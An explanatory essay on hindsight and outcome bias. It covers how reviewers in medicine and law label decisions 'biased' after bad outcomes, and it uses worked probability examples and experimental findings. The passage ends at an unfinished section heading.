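# Calling Decisions Biased After They Fail: Hindsight, Selection and Overcorrection

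## Heuristics, biases, and the difference between a bad decision and a bad outcome

Since the 1970s, when the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began publishing on judgement under uncertainty, "cognitive bias" has become a common explanation for decisions that go wrong. Doctors use it to explain missed diagnoses, and reviewers in law and intelligence use it to explain failures in their fields. But people usually apply the explanation after they know the outcome, and they might well have praised the same reasoning had it worked. Psychologists, philosophers and physicians disagree about how much that matters, and about what happens when people try to correct the biases they found this way.

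A pathologist who notices one feature on a slide of diseased skin and immediately names the disease looks experienced to colleagues if the diagnosis is right, and hasty if it is wrong. Crowley, Legowski and colleagues (2012), in *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system*, used software that judged pathologists in the same way. They recruited pathologists at two professional meetings, gave them up to 40 digital slides, and logged each finding and diagnosis they entered. Two of the software's rules picked out pathologists who, more than once in the session, entered a finding and then a diagnosis as their very next action. The rules differed only in that one counted a heuristic when the diagnosis was correct and the other counted a bias when it was incorrect.

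A heuristic is a rule of thumb for reaching a judgement or choice using only part of the available information. A pathologist who diagnoses from a single feature is using one. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, in a predictable direction. The standard, or norm, is the rule or value used to score the judgement, such as probability theory, expected utility (explained below) or the true value of a quantity. Because a bias is systematic, one wrong diagnosis doesn't show a bias, just as one dart to the left of the bullseye doesn't show that the thrower pulls to the left.

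A heuristic is a procedure, and a bias is a pattern in the errors produced by a procedure or by something else, such as wishful thinking. A reference page on LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning, makes this distinction for the availability heuristic, the habit of judging things more likely when they come to mind easily. The habit is useful and is not itself a bias, but it also causes systematic errors.

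Decision quality is how good a choice was given the information, time and options the person had when making it. Outcome quality is how well things turned out, which depends on chance as well as on the decision. Two biases make this distinction hard to apply in practice. Hindsight bias is rating an event as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is rating the same decision as worse when it turns out badly.

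A scenario from Baron and Hershey (1988), *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, helps to distinguish hindsight bias from outcome bias. A 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician goes ahead with it, and the man dies. A reviewer who now believes anyone could have seen that the risk was much higher than 8 percent shows hindsight bias. A reviewer who accepts the 8 percent but thinks less of the decision because the man died shows outcome bias. Experimenters have produced both effects.

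### Two ways to attach the label

In a laboratory, an experimenter can find a judgement biased without waiting for the outcome. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 100, and a test comes back positive for 90 percent of the people who have it and 9 percent of the people who don't. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. The other 9,900 are healthy, but 891 of them also test positive. The probability that someone who tests positive has the disease is therefore 90/981, or about 9 percent.

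Someone who answers "90 percent" has ignored how rare the disease is, an error that psychologists call base-rate neglect. If most participants err in that direction, the experimenter can establish a bias from the arithmetic alone, without knowing whether any particular patient turned out to be ill. Psychologists argue over whether experimenters have chosen the right standard, but the experimenters have at least chosen one. Academics still usually use "bias" in this sense. Amoretti and Lalumera (2026), in *Clarifying the muddle*, give the common definition of biases as systematic deviations from optimal reasoning, where statistical or logical norms determine what counts as optimal.

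A hospital that reviews a missed heart attack lacks a clear standard for judging the doctor's reasoning. Nobody wrote down the probability that a patient with those symptoms, on that evening, was having one. The reviewers may not know everything the doctor saw, and they may not agree on what a careful colleague would have concluded. But they know the result, and they can easily use it as the standard instead. They then infer that the doctor's reasoning was faulty because the patient had a heart attack and the doctor thought otherwise, and they have only to choose which bias to blame.

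This substitution appears in an official account of diagnosis, the National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), which a committee of the Institute of Medicine prepared. The committee introduced heuristics as mental shortcuts that help people decide but can also lead to errors, and then wrote, "When a heuristic fails, it is referred to as a cognitive bias." Taken literally, this means that whether a doctor's shortcut counts as a bias depends on the outcome. The sentence mentions no standard, and a single failure is enough. The next sentence is closer to the psychologists' usage, since it describes biases as predispositions to think in ways that lead to failures of judgement, and a person can have a predisposition before anything fails. The chapter thus contains two definitions, and its examples tend to follow the one that depends on results.

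The clearest case is the example of base-rate neglect, which the committee correctly defined as ignoring how common a disease is. In its illustration, a clinician thinks a patient has acid reflux because reflux is common, but the patient is having a heart attack, which is less likely. This clinician relied on the base rate. The decision may still deserve criticism, because a missed heart attack can kill, and chest pain may deserve a test even when a heart attack is improbable. But that criticism is about the stakes, so "base-rate neglect" is the wrong name for it. The committee probably applied the label because the diagnosis was wrong.

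The same chapter also explains decision quality well. The committee wrote that clinicians do not need to be certain before they treat, and that the choice to treat should depend on how sure they are and on the harms and benefits of both treating and finding out more. A doctor may reasonably give antibiotics to someone with a tick bite who turns out not to have been infected. But if the doctor used a rule of thumb, the decision could still be called a bias under the sentence about failed heuristics.

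The wording has a history in medicine. Croskerry (2002), in *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making*, told emergency physicians that shortcuts suit their crowded departments but occasionally fail: "When they do, we refer to them as cognitive errors." The article lists thirty such "failed heuristics", biases and related tendencies, and describes the errors as highly preventable. A record of failures alone can't establish that they were preventable, because that depends on whether the physician could have used something better at the time. The outcome-based wording was still in use after the 2015 report. The glossary of *Avoiding Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* (2020), an article for physicians in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, defines cognitive bias as what occurs when a heuristic "results in misdiagnosis". *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, however,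 treats as an oversimplification the idea that biases are simply the result of mental shortcuts going wrong.

If a shortcut leads doctors to err repeatedly in the same direction, comparing their diagnoses with the true ones over many cases will reveal a bias. Even then, the cause may still be unclear. The National Academies committee noted that doctors miss heart attacks in women more often than in men, and mentioned both gender bias and women's less typical symptoms as possible reasons. But one wrong diagnosis cannot show that the doctor reasoned badly from the evidence available at the time.

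The difference between the two usages is easiest to see when the doctor is right. Amoretti and Lalumera describe an emergency physician whose patient has pain in the lower right abdomen, nausea, vomiting and tenderness in the expected spot. The physician matches the patient to the textbook picture of appendicitis and acts quickly. Amoretti and Lalumera call this representativeness bias (judging by resemblance to a typical case) and argue that it is reliable in such a setting. Calling a reliable judgment biased makes sense if "bias" means departing from a norm, because a person can do that and still reach the right answer, but it is a contradiction if "bias" means a heuristic that failed.

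An applied study can also identify bias without checking whether the diagnosis was correct. Crowley and colleagues used a different rule for anchoring, which is fixing on an early impression. Their software looked for pathologists who entered a hypothesis, then further findings, then a diagnosis. It counted a bias if the new findings did not support the diagnosis and the pathologist never moved to one that they did support. This rule tests whether the diagnosis fits the findings the pathologist had already entered, so a pathologist could pass and still be wrong about the disease.

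### A good bet that loses

A small bet shows how a decision can be good and end badly. Option A gains 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 200 with probability 0.1. Option B pays 40 for certain. The standard way to compare them is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, which gives the expected value:

- Option A: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−200) = 90 − 20 = 70
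- Option B: 1 × 40 = 40

Option A is worth 30 more on average. Expected utility is calculated the same way, but it replaces money with how much each result matters to the person, which can change the answer. Someone who couldn't pay the rent after losing 200 may be right to take the 40. For anyone who can afford the loss, A is the better choice.

One time in ten, the person who chooses A loses 200 and ends up 240 worse off than with B. This is a good decision with a bad outcome. The person learns nothing new about the choice from the loss, because they had already given that possibility its proper weight. A reviewer who sees only the loss and the safe 40 the person turned down could easily call the choice overconfident.

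If the possible loss rises from 200 to 1,000, the expected value of Option A becomes 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, and choosing it over a certain 40 is a bad decision. The two options break even at a loss of 500. Option A still wins 100 nine times out of ten, so most people who make this mistake will think they judged well, and no one will review their decision.

Poker players have a disapproving word, "resulting", for judging a play by whether it won. The word appears in the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transportation managers. The guide defines the correct play as the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51 percent. This definition is a little too simple. It works when the sums at stake are the same for every play, but in the bet with the loss of 1,000, a 90 percent chance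 of winning is not enough. Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards as saying that the verdict on a bet "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

### Jackson's drug case

In the bet, the right choice usually turns out to be the best one too. In 1991, the philosopher Frank Jackson described a choice where this cannot happen. Mason (2013) quotes the case in full in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A is very likely to relieve the complaint without completely curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which.

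Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, puts numbers on a version of the case. A complete cure is worth 100, death −100, and the safe drug a certain 75. Jill gives each of the risky drugs an even chance of being the cure. With Jackson's names for the drugs, the choice looks like this:

| Jill prescribes | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
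|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A (safe) | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Drug B | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Drug C | −100 | 100 | 0 |

Jill should clearly prescribe drug A, even though another drug does better in both of the middle columns. When she prescribes it, she knows that one of the other drugs would work better and that someone may later be able to say which. Better information could change the right choice, but on these numbers she would have to be more than 87.5 percent sure that B was the cure. If she were 80 percent sure, B would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, which is still less than A's 75. Feldman chose the values arbitrarily, and anyone who counts a death as worse than −100 will want more certainty.

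Philosophers distinguish two senses of what Jill "ought" to do. In the objective sense, she ought to do whatever would in fact turn out best, which is to prescribe the drug that cures. In the prospective sense, she ought to do what a reasonable person would do with her evidence, which is to prescribe drug A. Some writers call this second sense subjective, but Mason keeps that word for what follows from the agent's own beliefs, reasonable or not. People use both senses in ordinary speech. Mason imagines Jill learning afterwards that blood type determines which drug cures, and remarking that the right thing would have been to prescribe B. John could say that Jill did the right thing in giving him the safe drug and that B would have been wrong. These remarks don't contradict each other, because Jill is interested in what to do next time and John in whether his doctor behaved sensibly.

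Mason (2017), in *Do the Right Thing*, argues that the prospective "ought" is not a best guess at the objective one, and the table supports this. Drug A has no chance of being the best choice in hindsight, while B and C each have an even chance. A doctor who wanted above all to choose the drug that turns out best would have to pick B or C and risk the patient's life.

Calling a decision biased criticizes how someone thought, so it is a criticism in the prospective sense. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), a post on a philosophy blog, uses the objective "ought" for what an ideal observer would hope a person chooses, whereas departing from the wisest choice on the evidence indicates "a kind of internal failure". The discovery that B was the cure shows only that Jill did not choose the objectively best drug, which she already knew.

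This doesn't excuse every decision that seemed right to the person who made it. In the version Mason defends, the test is what a reasonable agent would have believed in the circumstances, including reasonable estimates of the probabilities. Jackson's Jill has studied the literature carefully, but a doctor who never read it and sincerely believed all three drugs were safe would fail the test even if the patient recovered.

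Feldman is not persuaded. In earlier work he held that the doctor in a case like this ought to prescribe the drug that is actually best. In his 2006 paper he disputes the idea that expected utility gives people a more practical standard. Feldman found at least 24,000 prescription drugs available in the United States, so a real Jill would have well over a million alternatives, counting doses and combinations, rather than three. Each has a vast number of possible outcomes, and nobody could do a calculation that requires a value and a probability for every one.

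This objection seems right if expected utility is meant as a set of instructions. It is much weaker against the judgement that Jill should give John the safe drug, which a sensible person can reach without listing a million alternatives. Mason accepts that calculating expected utility can defeat its own purpose when it is too difficult or takes too long, and that it is sometimes better to deal with uncertainty by "some sort of heuristic device". A decision-maker has limited time and energy, so using a shortcut can be part of deciding well.

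## How knowing the outcome changes the verdict on a decision

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of events and asked how likely various outcomes had been. One account described a conflict in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas, with four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. Fischhoff told four groups of readers how the conflict had ended, giving each group a different outcome, and did not tell a fifth group the outcome. Each of the four groups rated the outcome it had been told as substantially more likely than the other groups did. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 LessWrong essay *Hindsight bias* describes this experiment but credits it to another paper from the same year.

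At least three of the four groups had heard something false, so learning the truth about 1814 can't explain the higher ratings. The ending also changed which details readers considered relevant, and they were mostly unaware of its influence. In further experiments, Fischhoff found that people who knew an outcome overestimated how likely they would have thought it beforehand and how likely it had seemed to others who didn't know it. A hospital reviewer who asks what a doctor should have expected makes a similar estimate.

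In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) divide the effect into three levels. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgement. For example, a voter who gave Barack Obama a 60 percent chance in August 2008 might recall, after the election, having said 80. Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen, and foreseeability is the belief that one personally knew it would. To measure memory distortion, researchers need people to record a prediction and later recall it. For inevitability, they can also compare people who know the outcome with people who don't. Roese and Vohs think the levels are partly separate but call the evidence for this sparse.

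Someone reviewing another person's decision usually made no prediction of their own to misremember, so the danger lies in the other two levels of hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs give the example of a malpractice suit against a physician who failed to detect a tumour on an X-ray that looks normal to the unaided eye. A second physician, testifying with a later X-ray on which the tumour is unmistakable, argues that the first should have seen it. Roese and Vohs define foreseeability as a belief about one's own ability to predict an outcome, but this witness goes further and claims that any competent doctor would have seen the tumour.

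Memory can still mislead a reviewer about the facts of a case. Roese and Vohs describe a 1999 experiment by Carli in which people read about a romantic encounter, and some learned that it had ended in rape. A week later, those people misremembered details of the encounter in ways that fitted that ending. Roese and Vohs also report that hindsight bias is stronger when an outcome is easy to explain, because a coherent story makes the outcome seem inevitable. People write incident reports partly to produce such a story.

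Hindsight is still useful for deciding what to do next. The later X-ray should guide the patient's treatment, and the hospital may want to change how it reads X-rays. Roese and Vohs see the error as using later knowledge to judge the skill of someone who didn't have it.

### The same operation, succeeding and failing

Hindsight bias alone could make a reviewer think worse of a decision to operate that turned out badly. To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey told participants the probabilities and gave them all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Otherwise, participants might reasonably have taken a bad result as a sign that the decision-maker had ignored a warning.

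In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions, including the bypass operation with an 8 percent risk of death. The scale ran from 3, for a clearly correct decision whose opposite would be inexcusable, to −3, for an incorrect and inexcusable one. Every student rated a version in which the operation succeeded and, elsewhere in the questionnaire, an otherwise identical version in which the man died. The physician's decision scored an average of 0.85 after success and −0.05 after failure. On the scale, these scores roughly correspond to "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too" and "the decision and its opposite are equally good".

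Across all the matched pairs, students rated the successful version higher 44 percent of the time, lower 9 percent of the time, and the same the rest of the time. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably made the effect look smaller than it is.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet those seven still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but the ratings of all four showed the bias. Reviewers who sincerely promise to disregard a death may therefore still be influenced by it without noticing.

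Readers of a medical case may imagine facts that the experimenters left out, such as a sign that the patient was frail. Baron and Hershey dealt with this by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300, which has an expected value of $240. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he declined it. Participants rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

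Their last experiment paired the better decision with the worse outcome. They asked 111 students in a decision-making course taught by Baron to imagine another student choosing between two decks of cards, where a red card would win $20 each for the participant and the other student. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mixture. In two versions of the story, the other student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is mostly black, but after a red card there is a good argument for staying. The student who switched after losing had therefore made a better decision than the one who switched after winning. But of the participants who read about wins, 13 became more willing to let that student choose for them and 1 became less willing. Of those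 who read about losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Baron and Hershey suspected that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. When they asked participants how much each argument mattered, the answers supported this for physicians' decisions to operate, but not for patients' decisions or for decisions about tests. Outcome bias may also come from habit. Judging decisions by their results is a good rule when little else is known, and people may keep following it when they already know everything relevant.

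### Larger samples

Twenty students is a very small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, preregistered their main hypotheses and analyses and repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person read only one version, as a real reviewer would. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The gap was wider when a physician had made the decision (1.81 against 0.45) than when the patient had (1.76 against 0.90).

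Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of the participants thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, and they still rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). But most of the others were not breaking a rule they accepted. To call their ratings biased, one has to argue that the rule itself was wrong, on the grounds that the physician already knew about the 8 percent risk. Some participants may also have taken "the outcome" to mean the possible results of the operation, which should count.

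A much larger repetition is harder to interpret. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the bypass case to 2,058 Americans as part of a long survey designed for testing whether language models can imitate individual people. The average rating was 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. But the operation's stated death rate also differed, at 8 percent in the version where the operation succeeded and 2 percent in the version where the patient died.

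| Ratings of the physician's decision | Stated risk of death (success version) | Stated risk of death (failure version) | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | 8% | 8% | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | 8% | 8% | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Toubia and colleagues, first time | 8% | 2% | 1.66 | 0.88 |
| Toubia and colleagues, repeated | 8% | 2% | 1.64 | 1.04 |

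The groups differed in both the outcome and the stated risk, so the gap of 0.78 is not a clean measure of outcome bias. But the difference in risk should have favored the failed operation, which had a 2 percent risk of death, compared with 8 percent for the successful one, and offered the same benefits. Toubia and colleagues note that people instead preferred the successful decision despite its greater risk.

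The experiment is therefore good evidence that the outcome matters. If the lower risk raised the ratings at all, equal risks would have produced a wider gap. This may be one reason Aiyer and colleagues found a gap of 1.36 for the physician, although the samples and the wording of the scale also differed. The last row of the table is from the same people answering again about four weeks later, so it shows the result is stable but is not an independent replication.

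Neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues included a group that heard no outcome, so it isn't clear from their results whether failure lowers the verdict or success raises it. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit*, did include one. They surveyed 191 Dutch doctors, most of them emergency physicians. The doctors read four cases and heard, at random, that each patient had done well or badly, or heard nothing. They then rated the care and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. In three of the cases, the outcome changed both answers:

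| Case | What doctors heard | Rated the care adequate | Estimated chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Bad outcome | 44% | 32.4% |
| | No outcome | 84% | 14.9% |
| | Good outcome | 88% | 20.0% |
| Trauma | Bad outcome | 9% | 43.5% |
| | No outcome | 31% | 32.1% |
| | Good outcome | 43% | 31.5% |
| Chest pain | Bad outcome | 5% | 62.2% |
| | No outcome | 8% | 49.2% |
| | Good outcome | 24% | 38.2% |

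The researchers had chosen the abdominal pain case as an example of good care. Doctors who heard no outcome approved of it almost as often as those who heard that the patient did well, so the bad outcome accounted for nearly all of the difference in approval. The chest pain case was an example of poor care. Few doctors approved of it when they heard no outcome, but three times as many did when they heard that the patient recovered, so a good outcome can apparently make doctors more likely to approve of a poor decision.

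Plaum and colleagues did not tell the doctors the true risk, so hindsight bias probably explains some of the harsher ratings. In the fourth case, a headache that had received excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference to either answer. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the bad result was so rare that the doctors recognized it as unlikely whichever outcome they were told.

### Finding biases in a doctor's reasoning

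People in these experiments judged whether a decision was good, or how likely a result had been, but they did not have to say what was wrong with the decision-maker's thinking. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked physicians to identify those errors in thinking, which makes their study the most direct test of whether knowing the outcome changes what people label a "cognitive bias".

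In an online survey, 37 physicians each read eight workups, which are accounts of how a doctor investigated a patient and reached a diagnosis. For each workup, they chose from a list the biases they thought were present. The outcome implied that the main diagnosis was correct in half the cases and wrong in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. Depending on the bias, they reported it 73 to 125 percent more often when the outcome implied an error.

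On average, physicians found 3.45 biases in an apparent error and 1.75 in a successful diagnosis, so the outcome accounts for 1.70 of the 3.45, or about half. Physicians who look for biases in a successful diagnosis will find some, but a hospital that reviews only its failures cannot discover this.

Zwaan and colleagues also measured whether the physicians agreed about which biases were present. A standard measure of agreement, called kappa, is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely:

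κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the individual biases, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.000 to 0.044. If two physicians each reported anchoring in half of all cases, they would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, and about 52 percent of the time with a kappa of 0.044.

The physicians tended not to identify the same biases. This is evidence against the explanation that a wrong diagnosis makes physicians read more carefully and notice biases that were there all along, because physicians who were finding real features of a workup should tend to find the same ones. Perhaps they noticed the same flaw but gave it different names. One physician might report anchoring where another reports premature closure, which is accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly. In that case, the physicians may have been right that something went wrong, but a hospital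 still could not rely on their labels to decide what to fix.

Zwaan and colleagues attribute the doubling to hindsight bias, but outcome bias could equally explain it, since they counted biases and did not ask how likely the correct diagnosis had seemed. The size of the change matters more than this distinction to someone reading a review of a failed diagnosis.

The small sample makes the exact figures uncertain but casts little doubt on the effect. Each physician judged eight cases, and chance would very rarely produce so large a difference (p < 0.00001). It is harder to know how far the result generalizes. The physicians were generalists who belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they had probably heard more about cognitive bias than most of their colleagues, which, if anything, should have helped them agree.

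A more serious limitation is that Zwaan and colleagues used ambiguous cases, which leave more room for disagreement and for the outcome to influence the verdict. Physicians would probably agree more about a workup with a glaring mistake, just as the Dutch doctors ignored the outcome when the care was excellent. The study suggests that reviewers can't reliably recognize a bias in a colleague's reasoning in the cases that doctors argue about, but it doesn't show that nobody ever can.

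The researchers also had a position in the debate. Four of Zwaan's five co-authors helped write *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (Norman, Monteiro and colleagues, 2016), which argued that much of the evidence for biased reasoning came from psychology students answering questions that needed no expertise. One of the four, Sherbino, introduced a podcast about the Zwaan paper in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 109* with a conflict-of-interest alert and the subtitle "The Bias Emperor has no clothes". These views can't have changed which biases the physicians chose, but they may have influenced the choice of cases. The best check would be for researchers who favour bias explanations to repeat the survey with workups in which they think the biases are clear.

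Software would at least apply the same rule every time. Crowley and colleagues reported that 51.2 percent of the cases pathologists got wrong involved at least one of the biases their software could detect, while 21.0 percent of the cases they got right involved at least one of the heuristics. Whether something was labeled a bias or a heuristic partly depended on whether the diagnosis was correct, so the difference between these percentages is weak evidence that biased thinking goes with error.

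Knowing the outcome can also influence an earlier step, when reviewers decide whether a diagnostic error occurred at all. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (2015) warns that reviewers who know the correct diagnosis will overestimate how probable it was at the time. They may then look for the bias behind an error that a reviewer who didn't know the diagnosis would not have found.

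### Negligence, and one patient with three endings

Roese and Vohs explain that in many countries, courts may judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether people can apply this standard, using a real case about a city that had decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge where a blockage could cause a flood. Participants learned that the city was negligent if the foreseeable probability of a flood was greater than 10 percent.

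Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which people judged a city's decision about flood precautions. One group knew only what the city knew when it made the decision, and 76 percent concluded that a flood was too unlikely to require precautions. A second group also knew that a flood had happened, and 57 percent found the city negligent. The experimenters told a third group about the flood but instructed them to avoid hindsight bias, and 56 percent found the city negligent.

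Of the people without hindsight, 24 percent thought the city should take precautions, while more than half of those with hindsight thought it was negligent not to. The two groups answered different questions, and people may be quicker to recommend a precaution than to condemn someone for leaving it out. If so, the real effect is larger than the gap between these figures. The warning did not work, which fits Baron and Hershey's finding that students who said decisions should not be judged by their outcomes still judged them that way.

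Roese and Vohs cite other experiments, besides the flood study, in which hindsight bias affected judgements of a defendant's conduct. LaBine and LaBine (1996) studied judgements of therapists, and Hastie and colleagues (1999) studied a train derailment.

It is hard to tell from a verdict alone how people reached it. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias in the Process*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) listened to focus groups of doctors discuss a case based on a real psychiatric case from a public database of homicide investigations in England. Each group first discussed the patient's risk without knowing what had happened. Halfway through, the researchers revealed one of three endings: a suicide, a homicide or no incident.

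Before they heard the ending, the doctors saw a potential for serious harm, especially to other people, and favoured assertive treatment and admission to hospital. None of the endings changed the plan they preferred, but the endings did change how they saw the case. Doctors who heard about the homicide emphasized parts of the patient's letter about risk to others that they had given less attention before. Those who heard about the suicide said they had been too sensitive to the risk to others. Those who heard that nothing had gone wrong thought much better of the original management plan than they had earlier.

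These results are preliminary and come from ten doctors, and people in a group influence one another. But they fit Fischhoff's finding that an outcome changes which facts seem relevant, and they show how this can happen without anyone inventing evidence. The doctors who heard about the homicide could quote a real passage as a warning sign, while those who heard about the suicide could say that worrying about violence had distracted them. A reviewer who has heard only one ending can't easily notice that the same letter would have supported the other criticism.

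## When an outcome is evidence about the decision

Some of the extra blame that follows a failure is justified. Suppose that 80 percent of the decisions in a hospital are sound and 20 percent are unsound. Sound decisions fail 10 percent of the time, and unsound ones fail 30 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 decisions, the results look like this:

| | Sound | Unsound | Share that are unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
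| All 1,000 decisions | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| The 140 that fail | 80 | 60 | 43% |
| The 860 that succeed | 720 | 140 | 16% |

A reviewer who knows only that a decision failed should raise the probability that it was unsound from 20 percent to 60/140, or about 43 percent. But 80 of the 140 failures followed sound decisions, so a reviewer who blamed the doctor for every failure would be wrong more often than right.

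The calculation is shorter with odds. Before the failure, the odds that the decision was unsound are 1 to 4. Unsound decisions fail three times as often as sound ones, so the failure triples the odds, making them 3 to 4.

The strength of the evidence depends on that ratio of failure rates, not on how bad the outcome was. Suppose surgical teams that count their instruments leave one inside a patient in 1 operation in 1,000, and teams that skip the count do so in 1 in 20. The ratio is 50, so a single forgotten instrument would raise the probability that the team skipped the count from 20 percent to about 93 percent. A death is worse than a forgotten instrument, but it is weak evidence of carelessness if careful and careless teams lose nearly the same share of patients. Reviewers seldom know these rates, so they often can't tell how much a failure should change their judgment of the decision.

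Baron and Hershey, whose experiments demonstrated outcome bias, accepted that outcomes can be evidence about decisions. They wrote that someone who knows only that a space shuttle has been lost can reasonably start from the hypothesis that somebody decided badly. In 1992 they criticized researchers who had called judging decisions by their outcomes a bias without ruling out that it was reasonable. They concluded that when the decision-maker has, or should have, more information than the judge, "outcome can be a valid, albeit imperfect ..." (quoted in Sanchirico, *Finding Error*, 2003).

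Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. In logic, this is the fallacy of reasoning that because bad decisions lead to failure, a decision that failed must have been bad. A reviewer can conclude that a failure makes a bad decision more likely without making this mistake. The charge would be fair against a reviewer who concluded from the failure alone that the doctor had probably decided badly, because 57 percent of failed decisions in the example are sound. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first settling whether those judgments are biased.

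### What the decision-maker knew

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2019) makes the stronger claim that hindsight bias itself, which psychologists almost universally regard as irrational, is often perfectly rational. He accepts the two claims usually offered as reasons for calling it irrational. The first is that evidence is sometimes misleading, so an event can happen even though people were right to think it improbable. The second is that whether a hypothesis is true makes no difference to how strongly a given body of evidence supports it.

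His definition concerns a reviewer and a decision-maker, A, who did not know whether some hypothesis H was true. H might be that a train will derail. ES_A(H) is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which A's evidence supported H, and P is the reviewer's probability. The reviewer shows hindsight bias if learning that H is true makes them more confident that A's evidence supported H strongly, meaning above some threshold t:

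P(ES_A(H) > t | H) > P(ES_A(H) > t)

Hedden also gives a version without a threshold, in which learning H raises the reviewer's expected value for the degree of support:

Σ n × P(ES_A(H) = n | H) > Σ n × P(ES_A(H) = n)

Hedden's argument works for either version, because both describe a change in the reviewer's opinion without including a standard that would make the change an error. If he is right, some hindsight bias is not a cognitive bias in the usual sense.

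Hedden's first premise is that an outcome is evidence about what the decision-maker knew. If evidence consists only of truths, nobody can have had evidence that logically ruled out an event that later happened. Hedden also assumes that evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, and he warns that denying this leads to general scepticism. A derailment therefore makes it more likely that the railroad had evidence of danger.

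In the derailment experiment, participants received much of the evidence, including expert testimony on possible causes and a safety board's declaration that the track was hazardous. Hedden replies that no short briefing can contain everything a long-time railroad employee has seen. Nor can one contain everything a therapist has observed in a room with a patient.

This premise seems right for most accidents, but it can fail when someone is trying to mislead the decision-maker. Hedden's example is an evil demon who plants misleading evidence. A general planning a surprise attack similarly tries to mislead the enemy, so the attack may even be evidence that the enemy's intelligence pointed elsewhere. Where the premise does hold, it justifies only a higher estimate than before, which may still be low. A reviewer who thought a doctor's findings made a heart attack 1 percent likely might reasonably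 raise that estimate to 3 percent after the patient has one.

Sanchirico, a law professor, made a similar argument about juries and proposed an experiment that shows how large the change should be. An experimenter fills one urn with 75 red balls and 25 black ones, fills another with 25 red and 75 black, and flips a coin to choose one. Group 1 sees a ball drawn from the chosen urn and returned to it while Group 2 is out of the room. Group 1 should then be 75 percent confident that the urn is mostly red if the ball was red, and 25 percent confident if it was black. Group 2 should be 50 percent confident in either case.

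The experimenter then draws a red ball in front of everyone. Group 2 should now be 75 percent confident that the urn is mostly red, so the probability that Group 1's private ball was red becomes:

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

The public ball is like an accident, and Group 1 is like a manufacturer that tested its product before selling it. Sanchirico argues that if a microwave blew up in the plaintiff's apartment, jurors should think it more likely that microwaves also blew up in the company's laboratory. But in the urn example, Group 2's average estimate of Group 1's confidence that the urn is mostly red rises only from 50 percent to about 56 percent (0.625 × 75 + 0.375 × 25).

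*The skewing effect of outcome evidence* gives the example of a road accident, which may suggest how fast someone was driving. Lawyers disagree about how courts should treat such evidence. Behavioural economists have proposed changing the legal standard or demanding more evidence to correct for hindsight bias. Rational choice theorists reply that factfinders are updating their probabilities properly. In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin argues that bad outcomes can indicate bad decisions. She applies this to civil rights, contracts, special education and civil procedure, where courts have disagreed about whether to consider outcomes, and concludes that a better theory would let courts accept the value of this evidence more readily.

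### How the inference weakens

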